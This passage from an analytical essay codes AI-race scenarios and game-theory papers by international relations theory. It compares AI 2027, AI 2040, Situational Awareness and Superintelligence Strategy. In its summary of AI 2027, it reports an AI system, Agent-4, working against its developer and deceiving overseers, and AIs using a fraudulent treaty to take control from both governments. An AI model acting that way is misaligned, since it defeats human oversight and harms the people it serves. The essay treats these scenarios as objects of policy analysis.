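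The two countries are identical, perfectly informed and free of internal politics. Whether they can cooperate depends on the size of the prize, the danger and the advantage of haste, not on the character of either state. But danger alone does not stop a race that has begun. Once one country rushes, both face the cost c whatever the second country does, so the second should rush too.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and ends the game. Whether repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, as institutionalists hope, now depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose the gain from rushing exceeds the danger by 2, and each country commits to one strategy for the whole game. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it yields at least 0.22 more than rushing alone in each round before AGI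 arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 2. An author's engineering forecast that AGI will arrive next year therefore removes much of the institutionalist case for cooperation.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, shows the same pattern. It models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Finally, Root adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AGI to others. These could create conditions for the two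 countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Two of Root's results make the usual labels harder to apply. Sabotage is the bad outcome of his opening game, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the threat of sabotage the basis of deterrence. Repeated play, which Axelrod and Keohane relied on to sustain cooperation, makes matters worse in Root's analysis. A coder who judged by outcomes would call most of his games realist and the last one institutionalist, although the players are the same two countries throughout. The cooperation he describes is narrow, since two rivals could agree to keep AGI from others and still compete with each other.

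In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when self-interest favours a pause. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They ask how bad losing control must be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, before a state prefers to pause. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states.

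| Winner's advantage (1 = winner takes all) | Technological uncertainty | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. Above 8.9 times, both pause even if they don't trust each other. Between those thresholds, their choice depends on how much they trust each other. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers both thresholds.

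When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. This happens in the model if the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the harm from losing control is between about 1 and 3.7, and the other values are as in the top row. The August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027* describes the reverse, because the American officials expect to lose their lead if they halt. In the model, the leader remains the likely winner after pausing.

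Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence of what that government would give up for safety. David Tan starts from the opposite observation, that the United States and China are speeding up investment even though they acknowledge a possible catastrophe. He models this as a preemption game in which both countries would suffer the catastrophe.

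### One forecast and eight worlds

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which appeared in 2025, is a forecast built almost entirely on one technological premise. It treats access to AI capabilities as the single factor that overwhelmingly decides what happens between states. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive over everyone. Superpowers respond with a race that they pay for and protect, and the race ends in one of three ways:

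- The laggards see that time is against them and attack the leader's AI programme, which starts a highly destructive war.
- The leader's AI escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
- The leader keeps control of its AI and can dictate to every other country.

Middle powers have little chance of competing in this race or stopping it. They can ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager can succeed only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a great war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty.

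Much of the paper's resemblance to offensive realism comes from its premise that a lead in AI always grows. Under that premise, a state that ranks second today will be helpless later, so any government that values its independence has to worry. If AI progress stalls before AI can automate research, the forecast becomes much less definite. Other dangers remain, including new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation, but no single factor decides the outcome.

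The forecast does make one large assumption about states, that they fail to coordinate to prevent dangerous AI, but it does not claim that coordination is impossible. In a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, eva b recommends that middle powers join a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without relying on the superpowers to cooperate at first. This recommendation is close to institutionalism, while the forecast is close to realism, but they are consistent because the agreement would end the failure to coordinate that the forecast assumes.

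Jake Sullivan, the American National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, consider eight possible worlds instead of choosing a single premise. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, derives these worlds from three questions: whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

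| Technology | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | A contest to reach and secure the frontier first | The United States leads alone and can slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | A defensive race, with more need for resilience | A brief American lead, with a choice of how to use it |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long race to innovate and to spread AI use | A comfortable American lead |
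| Limited AI, easy to copy | A race to spread American systems abroad | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G networks |

Two of the three questions are about technology, and the answer to the third depends partly on the other two. Sullivan and Feldman expect China's choice to depend on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. They think China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also treats AI's effect on geopolitics as dependent on how the technology develops.

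Their view of a restraint agreement between Washington and Beijing even depends on how hard superintelligence is to copy, though the two states' interests are the same either way. If it is hard to copy and China is racing, they consider a deal plausible but fragile, because of distrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. If it is easy to copy, both countries face the danger of it reaching terrorists and rogue states, and a deal might be more viable.

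In all eight of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, the United States aims to sustain its advantages over China. They vary the technology and China's strategy but not this aim, so the preference for an American lead comes from their politics. Even where a lead hardly matters, they would have the United States seek one, through exports instead of frontier research.

### Do authors choose the technology to suit their politics?

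A sceptic could object that authors' politics shape their assumptions about technology. Someone who wants American dominance has a motive to believe that superintelligence is near and decisive, while someone who wants a treaty has a motive to believe that nobody can control it. If so, a coder should treat the technological premise as a political view.

There is some evidence of motivated argument. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare with past groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation and exaggerated foreign threats. Their evidence is limited to how China talks and behaves in public,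 though, and Roussel and colleagues mention a roadmap to superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. The disputed story is mostly a claim about what China wants, so it would bias p in the worked game more than T.

Writers who believe AI could give one state a decisive advantage are not mostly hawks, so their technological premise does not simply follow from their politics. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues also take a decisive advantage seriously, but they conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. They doubt that China would let America win without a preventive war, or that Washington would use its lead for safety. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*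 has perhaps the strongest version of the premise, and its follow-up asks for a ban.

The sceptic is right about two narrower points. First, the published scenarios probably overstate how widely people hold the premise, because authors who think AI will level off have less reason to write about a struggle for superintelligence. The premise makes the subject urgent for hawks and doves alike. Second, some beliefs about technology are already part of theories of international relations. Defensive realists have long held that nuclear weapons make it almost impossible to conquer a state that has them. A scholar who shares that view will probably doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and it would be hard to tell whether the doubt came from engineering or from theory.

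A coder can usually test where a scenario's rivalry comes from by changing the technological premise. If the governments would stop racing once a lead was worth little, or once both could detect a secret project in time, the race is weak evidence that the scenario assumes realism. If they would keep racing, the scenario assumes something about how states behave.

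## What do AI 2027 and AI 2040 assume about states?

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* come from the same small group and start from the same rivalry between the United States and China. The race continues in the main ending of *AI 2027*, while in *AI 2040* the two governments stop it. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040* in July 2026, called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The governments' different behavior may therefore not reflect a change in the group's view of states.

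### The race in AI 2027

In AI 2027, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the middle of 2026, much of it in older or smuggled chips. China's DeepCent is six months behind the American company OpenBrain. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and has avoided a push for AGI, but party hawks persuade him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. This is close to what Waltz expected of competing states, since pressure from a rival overrides the leader's own preferences.

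Chinese intelligence agencies also plan to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is by then at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

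This part of the story contains a security dilemma. China isolates its data centre to protect it, which leaves the United States few ways to slow the Chinese project short of physical attack. This helps to explain why the White House requests a strike plan in August. By October, opponents of a slowdown at OpenBrain think that sabotage would probably require such strikes.

Much of the rivalry in *AI 2027* comes from its premise that AI will greatly speed up AI research. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, twice the share of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. If America's lead were in danger, the White House could seize the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which would raise the company's share to 50 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind, and because OpenBrain's research runs at 25 times the normal speed, those two months equal more than four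 years of ordinary progress in algorithms. If the AIs only doubled the speed of research, the lag would equal four months of ordinary progress, and the governments would have much less reason to race.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs in September that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

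By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI systems themselves may be dangerous. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues.

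### What realism does not explain

Most of AI 2027 fits offensive realism. The weaker state steals what it can't build, then asks for limits, and the stronger one refuses because it expects to win. But the two endings diverge at a committee's vote on whether to continue or slow down. The rival and the lead are the same in both endings, so the international situation alone can't explain the different decisions. In the racing ending, the result would have been reversed if two members had changed their votes. The endings differ because of a disagreement inside one state, which structural realists leave out of their explanations.

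OpenBrain's influence is also hard to fit into a structural theory. In February, technology executives who advise the President talk him out of nationalising the company, and in November OpenBrain's leaders give him the argument for refusing the treaty. The leaders may believe what they tell him, but the company also benefits from continuing. Scholars who trace foreign policy to powerful domestic interests would call this explanation liberal in the broad sense, though not institutionalist.

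Public opinion has less effect. In AI 2027, public anger over Agent-4 helps to bring about the Oversight Committee in October, so the public has some influence on who makes decisions. But it has no visible effect on decisions about China. Most Americans support negotiating with China by November, and the President refuses anyway.

The divisions between hawks and doves are weaker evidence against realism than they seem. In Beijing, even the doves suggest trying harder to steal OpenBrain's weights, perhaps by getting into a data centre, so both camps assume that China must catch up. In Washington, tighter export controls and surveillance of OpenBrain's staff satisfy the hawks for a time.

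In AI 2027, America's treatment of its allies fits realism quite well. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external deployment, so Britain isn't told about the systems the company uses internally. In August the White House gives limited access to its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) because it may need their goodwill in a conflict. They are outraged in October when they learn how little they have seen. European leaders then hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A realist could call this balancing, in which weaker states combine against the strongest, although these states can do little besides protest. An institutionalist might point out that the agreement with Britain failed because it defined deployment too narrowly.

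In both endings of AI 2027, Washington and Beijing eventually make a deal, and their AI systems help design a new AI to enforce it. In the racing ending, the deal is a fraud that the AIs use to take control from both governments. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government.

In these deals, *AI 2027* has the two rivals try to build an enforcer that would stand above both states, the kind of authority that realists say is missing. They can do this only because the technology has become so powerful. The endings are therefore weaker evidence of institutionalism than they would be if the rivals kept a treaty through monitoring and repeated dealings, which would contradict realism.

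### Two doubts about the forecast

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario assumes the leading AI's capabilities grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He argues that if one AI can design new weapons and factories within a few years, other people should also have much better AI by then, and could use it to protect their computers and detect new diseases.

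This objection is about technology, but it affects what readers should expect of states. If defences improve as quickly as weapons, a lead is worth less, and a defensive realist would expect a rough balance instead of a race. The objection is more persuasive about allies and ordinary citizens than about China. China's DeepCent, the main rival, also uses AIs to speed up its research, but it falls behind because OpenBrain moves faster.

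Another doubt concerns the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that AI 2027 drew on to test its plot. These exercises can reveal a move that the writers missed or a decision that no player would make. But if the players already think that great powers always race, the exercises will probably produce races. They are better evidence that likely readers will find the plot believable than that it is a good forecast.

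### The agreement in AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Each lets the other inspect its facilities and can disable the other's new computing power, and no single world regulator oversees them. The AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without "decisive action" by both governments, and that the agreement delays it by ten years. *AI 2040* therefore still treats a race as the default. The project calls its plan "plausible enough to aim for", which is a weaker claim than saying that governments are likely to adopt it.

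There is a good case for calling the plan institutionalist. Both governments give up a chance of winning because they expect to be better off in absolute terms if neither loses control of its AI. They rely on inspectors for information about each other. Postponing superintelligence by ten years also helps the treaty survive because, as the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues suggests, the delay creates some of the future dealings on which the treaty depends.

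The same reasoning suggests that cheating becomes more tempting as 2040 approaches, because the two governments have fewer years of cooperation left to protect. One commenter on the announcement believes the writers expect the treaty to fall apart eventually and the arms race to resume, so that the delay is useful only if safety research gets ahead of AI capabilities. An institutionalist could accept a temporary agreement, but a realist would not be surprised if it failed when winning the race came within reach.

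Realists can also read the plan as an example of arms control between rivals. Each government keeps a means of punishing the other and doesn't hand its security to a higher authority. The threat of punishment would still work even if the inspectors' reports led only to protests. Cold War governments made arms agreements without becoming friends or giving up deterrence.

In the simple treaty game, the power to disable a rival's chips can make up for imperfect inspection when the prize for racing alone is moderate, but it helps much less when the prize is control of the world. Without that power, a state caught cheating still gets 1, because it can go on racing. Suppose it gets −10 instead, because its rival switches off its new chips. If racing alone is worth 10, inspectors need to catch 35 per cent of cheating in time, down from 78 per cent. If racing alone is worth 100, they need to catch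 88 per cent, down from 98.

A government that can disable its rival's chips in response to cheating could also disable them even if the rival hasn't cheated. If doing so first prevented the rival from responding, each side would have a reason to act early in a crisis. The arrangement is safer if each side can still disable the other's chips after losing its own, much as nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first attack.

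The table compares the two works on the seven questions.

| Question | *AI 2027* (forecast) | *AI 2040: Plan A* (recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | Governments, with a company and a committee steering American decisions: mixed | Two governments, through an agreement that they police themselves: mixed |
| 2. What do states want? | Security through a lead: realist | To avoid a disaster that would harm both: institutionalist, though a defensive realist could agree |
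| 3. Do they count gains relatively? | Yes: realist | Not enough to prevent a deal: institutionalist |
| 4. What does a lead bring? | The power to disarm or overthrow a rival: realist | A danger that each side needs some means to stop: defensive realist |
| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | Very little: structural realist | No, since each side has the same means of checking the other: structural realist |
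| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | Nothing, while the leader expects to win; later, an AI that enforces it: realist | Inspection, with a threat to disable chips behind it: institutionalist, with realist enforcement |
| 7. What prevents war? | Nuclear deterrence, which AI may undermine: realist | Shared benefits and the threat to disable chips: mixed |

*AI 2027* leans clearly towards realism. The answers for *AI 2040* give neither theory a majority, so its classification depends on which answers deserve the most weight. The third and sixth answers favour institutionalism. A realist who expects a race for a decisive lead needs a further reason to think the leader would sign an agreement. The plan relies on two such reasons, a shared danger and inspectors who can report in time, and both are institutionalist. "Institutionalism with realist enforcement" therefore describes the plan slightly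 better than "arms control between realists". A reader who thinks governments would ignore the inspectors without the threat to disable chips could reasonably choose the second label.

### Who has to change their mind?

The pause treaty in *AI 2027* fails because the President thinks America is winning, and better inspection would not change that belief. For Plan A to work, American leaders would also have to believe that winning the race is too dangerous, or that they can't be sure of winning it.

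Friedman objects to the "awakening" of Chinese leaders in *AI 2040*. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader has already had such an awakening by November 2027, while the American President remains unconvinced. A critic who combines the two works might therefore apply the objection to Washington first. The leading state usually has more to give up, and in *AI 2027* the American government refuses even though it already has evidence of Agent-4's deception.

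Governments do sometimes revise their view of a danger, and the Oversight Committee nearly did. A constructivist would not be surprised if a rivalry changed because the rivals came to understand it differently. But inspection equipment can't give governments a reason to want inspection, and a plan that depends on such a change should include an explanation of what would cause it.

Friedman also raises the problem of relative gains, which can be illustrated with the computing shares from *AI 2027*. Suppose that American companies have 70 units of computing power and China has 10, and that a treaty allows both to build more. If each adds 60, the totals become 130 and 70, and America goes from having seven times as much computing power as China to less than twice as much. If each doubles what it has, the totals become 140 and 20, and America's lead grows from 60 units to 120. Each rule gives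 one government a reason to complain, even though both gain computing power.

The ability to disable each other's chips is a partial answer, because computing power that America can switch off is less of a military threat to it. This works for the new chips that the agreement covers, but not for older chips, hidden chips, or knowledge that a government could use on a small number of machines.

Several comments under the AI Futures Project announcement discuss that last problem. One commenter fears that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants to stop them from publishing their ideas. He proposes permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter points out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could run many superintelligent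 systems without the other finding out. The deal would last only if both governments feared losing control of these systems too much to run them even in secret.

In *AI 2040*, by contrast, research is open to the public and there are measures to slow progress in algorithms. Openness makes it harder for one government to gain a secret lead in ideas. But a government could still use public ideas in a hidden project, and inspectors who look for large data centres might miss a project that needs few chips. Monitoring would then help little, and the agreement would depend on what both governments want and fear.

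A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, suggests restricting the supply of chips more heavily instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Compliance would be easier to inspect because chips are physical objects, but an efficient algorithm would still threaten the plan. The scenario also includes an alternative called Plan S, which aims to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. One of the writers says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The group is therefore not committed to the exact terms of its main agreement, though both alternatives need governments to accept some limit on what they could build.

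### The premises and the diplomacy of 2026

The real US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI well before November 2027, when a treaty is refused in *AI 2027*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

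The President went to the May 2026 meeting in Beijing even though a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, as reported in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the theft of Agent-2 leads to cyberattacks and military movements around Taiwan. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the memo did not describe a single theft that put China within reach of the lead, and the public would not necessarily know about covert retaliation.

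The governments' teams discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese State Council called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the passages that ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions limiting or inspecting AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

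An incident channel is a much smaller commitment than a pause, but it still needs institutions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed because, in his view, the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His explanation resembles the premise of *AI 2027*, although he also thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

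China's public position also partly resembles the earlier scenario, in which the weaker side is keener on limits. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That objection would not rule out *AI 2040*'s agreement, which has no world regulator, but inspectors and limits on American companies might meet the same resistance.

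Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The United States also introduced new restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres.

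Bessent presented the agreement and the race as separate matters, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead" (interview reported in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Frudd also quotes Trump as supporting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the belief in a decisive strategic advantage. American leaders can evidently hold the belief that drives the race in *AI 2027* and still talk to China about safety. They have not yet agreed to a limit that would reduce their lead, and it is unclear whether they would.

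Realists, institutionalists and constructivists can each explain the US-China talks on AI. A realist would say that rivals often set up hotlines because these reduce the risk of accidents without changing the balance of power. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said in December that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An institutionalist would see the talks as the small first steps that Jervis recommended, especially as Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. His speech was reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

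A constructivist might pay more attention to the leaders' language of friendship. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Taken literally, the remark is a reason to worry about what happens when either leaves office, and an institutionalist would want an arrangement that outlasts them both.

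The events therefore count against only the crudest version of either scenario. They show that believing it is ahead doesn't stop a government from negotiating about AI. They don't show whether an American president would refuse a pause with superintelligence months away. They don't test *AI 2040* either, because neither country has admitted inspectors to its data centres or given the other a means of disabling its chips.

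The incident channel could provide more informative evidence. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. If one government used the channel to report an accident that embarrassed it or revealed a new capability, that would be some evidence that the two can share information even when doing so harms them. Silence would be harder to interpret, since a government might be hiding an incident or have nothing to report.

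## What do Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy assume about states?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) urges the United States to win the race to superintelligence by a wide margin. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published nine months later by Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that China would respond to such an attempt and might sabotage it. Both texts accept that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage. They differ mainly in what they assume a rival state would do when it sees that another is about to gain that advantage.

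### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence will decide military power. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the advantage from a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that this would probably be enough to destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by sending mouse-sized drones to sabotage it.

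The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do in open desert against a state without nuclear weapons, but a lead doesn't settle every conflict. The United States had a much larger lead over the Taliban, who returned to power in 2021 because Washington was no longer willing to continue the war. Aschenbrenner could answer that a struggle over superintelligence would be a fight for survival and neither side would hold back. But then the rival's nuclear weapons would matter most, and a few that survived a first strike could make victory ruinous.

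Aschenbrenner next argues that an authoritarian lead would be intolerable. Dictators have always had to fear coups and revolts, and an army and police force of obedient robots would remove that fear for good. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He thinks the free world cannot take that chance, given the party's record.

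A lead would also give the United States time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months to make sure it controlled its systems, but with only two months it would almost certainly race. Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete by stealing American algorithms and by building faster, since in a decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that falling months behind might be permanent, and would be tempted to break out of the treaty.

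The fourth step is a government project, which Aschenbrenner predicts by 2027 or 2028 in the chapter *The Project*. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars and democracies to form a coalition. He thinks Washington will act late and clumsily, then on a huge scale. His precedents are the pandemic, when Congress went from inaction to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks, and the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941.

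Finally, once its lead was secure, the United States could stop superintelligence from spreading and offer China a deal from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the bargain with military power.

### Is "AGI realism" realist?

Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism". Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists its three tenets: governments should treat superintelligence as a national security issue, the United States must lead, and "we must not screw it up". Aschenbrenner answers most of the seven coding questions as an offensive realist would. He measures a state's gains against those of its rivals, treats a lead as a means of dominance, and assumes that both agreements and peace depend on American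 strength.

Aschenbrenner plainly departs from structural realism on the fifth question, whether a rival's type of government matters. If Britain or Japan were close to superintelligence, he would presumably welcome either into the democratic coalition, and he already counts British laboratories on the American side. A structural realist would expect Britain and Japan to worry about an America that could destroy any rival's forces without serious losses. For Aschenbrenner, China's government is the main reason America must win, so the race he recommends would lose most of its purpose if China were a democracy.

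"Liberal primacy" is a more accurate label than realism, because Aschenbrenner favours American primacy out of trust in democracies. Democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight one another, only partly supports his position. It could explain why America's allies need not fear the United States, but it does not imply that a democracy will treat a dictatorship with restraint. Immanuel Kant, an early source of the theory, wanted republics to form a federation of free states, whereas Aschenbrenner's coalition has a leader that could overpower the other members.

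Situational Awareness bases its trust in democracy on domestic checks that it says have lasted hundreds of years, including courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. But its case against dictators is that robot soldiers never refuse orders. An American president with the same army would not have to persuade any generals either. This weakens the argument by removing one of the checks it relies on, but does not defeat it, because elections and courts would remain.

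The deal with China has a similar weakness. If America could disable China's nuclear forces, China would lose the means of retaliation that institutionalists rely on, and any promise to leave its government alone would depend on the goodwill of whoever was president. Chinese leaders might still sign if the alternative was worse, but they would have good reason to stop America from gaining that ability.

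Deogin sees a dilemma here. If China understands what superintelligence could do to its nuclear deterrent, it may attack before America builds it. If China doesn't understand this, it isn't racing, and much of the case for haste disappears. The best reply available to Aschenbrenner is that China might notice late or fear war more than defeat, which is possible but risky to plan on. Deogin adds that war seems to be the usual outcome of *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI, though a game is only weak evidence about how governments would behave.

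### Deterrence by sabotage

Unlike most of this literature, *Superintelligence Strategy* states its theory of international relations. It does not name the theory, but nearly all of it is consistent with Kenneth Waltz's structural realism. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states build up their strength to protect themselves because there is no central authority above them. States compete from necessity rather than a wish to dominate, and they try to preserve their relative power.

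Other states therefore can't ignore a bid for superintelligence, because a bidder that succeeds can dictate to everyone and one that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. Rivals will threaten to disrupt the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Superintelligence Strategy calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It rejects the American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence recommended by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It argues that satellites could easily find such a site in the desert, that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

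Superintelligence Strategy also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody can yet verify compliance. It assumes that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force.

The other two parts of the strategy are non-proliferation and competitiveness. Every government gains if terrorists can't obtain AI that designs pathogens, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose to track advanced chips, guard the weights of powerful models and have companies block dangerous uses. This argument relies on a shared, absolute gain, as an institutionalist's would. For competitiveness, they recommend making chips at home in case of a conflict over Taiwan, admitting more foreign AI scientists and adopting AI weapons.

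| Question | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | Governments, after taking over from companies, and a democratic coalition: mostly realist | States, with terrorists and AI systems as further threats: mostly realist |
| 2. What do states want? | Survival and pre-eminence; for America, also the survival of freedom: mixed | Security: defensive realist |
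| 3. Do they count gains relatively? | Yes: realist | Yes between great powers, less so against terrorists: realist |
| 4. What does a lead bring? | Dominance, and time for safety: offensive realist | Alarm and sabotage, if it threatens to become a monopoly: defensive realist |
| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | Yes, it is the reason to win: liberal in the broad sense | Very little between great powers: structural realist |
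| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | American military power: realist | The threat of force, helped by verification: realist |
| 7. What prevents war? | One side's superior strength: offensive realist | Mutual threats of sabotage: defensive realist |

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more consistently realist than *Situational Awareness*. It resembles Aschenbrenner's outlook only in its stated aim of keeping the "broader Western world" at the forefront, and its argument for deterrence is the same whichever government is ahead.

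The disagreement between the two texts is partly technical. Aschenbrenner calls controlling superintelligence a solvable problem. Hendrycks and colleagues think humans would probably lose control if AI systems took over AI research at full speed. They fear that officials in a race would accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent, and contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at no more than three in a million. Anyone who agrees that loss of control is likely has a reason to oppose a race, whatever theory of states they hold.

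### When would the threat of sabotage work?

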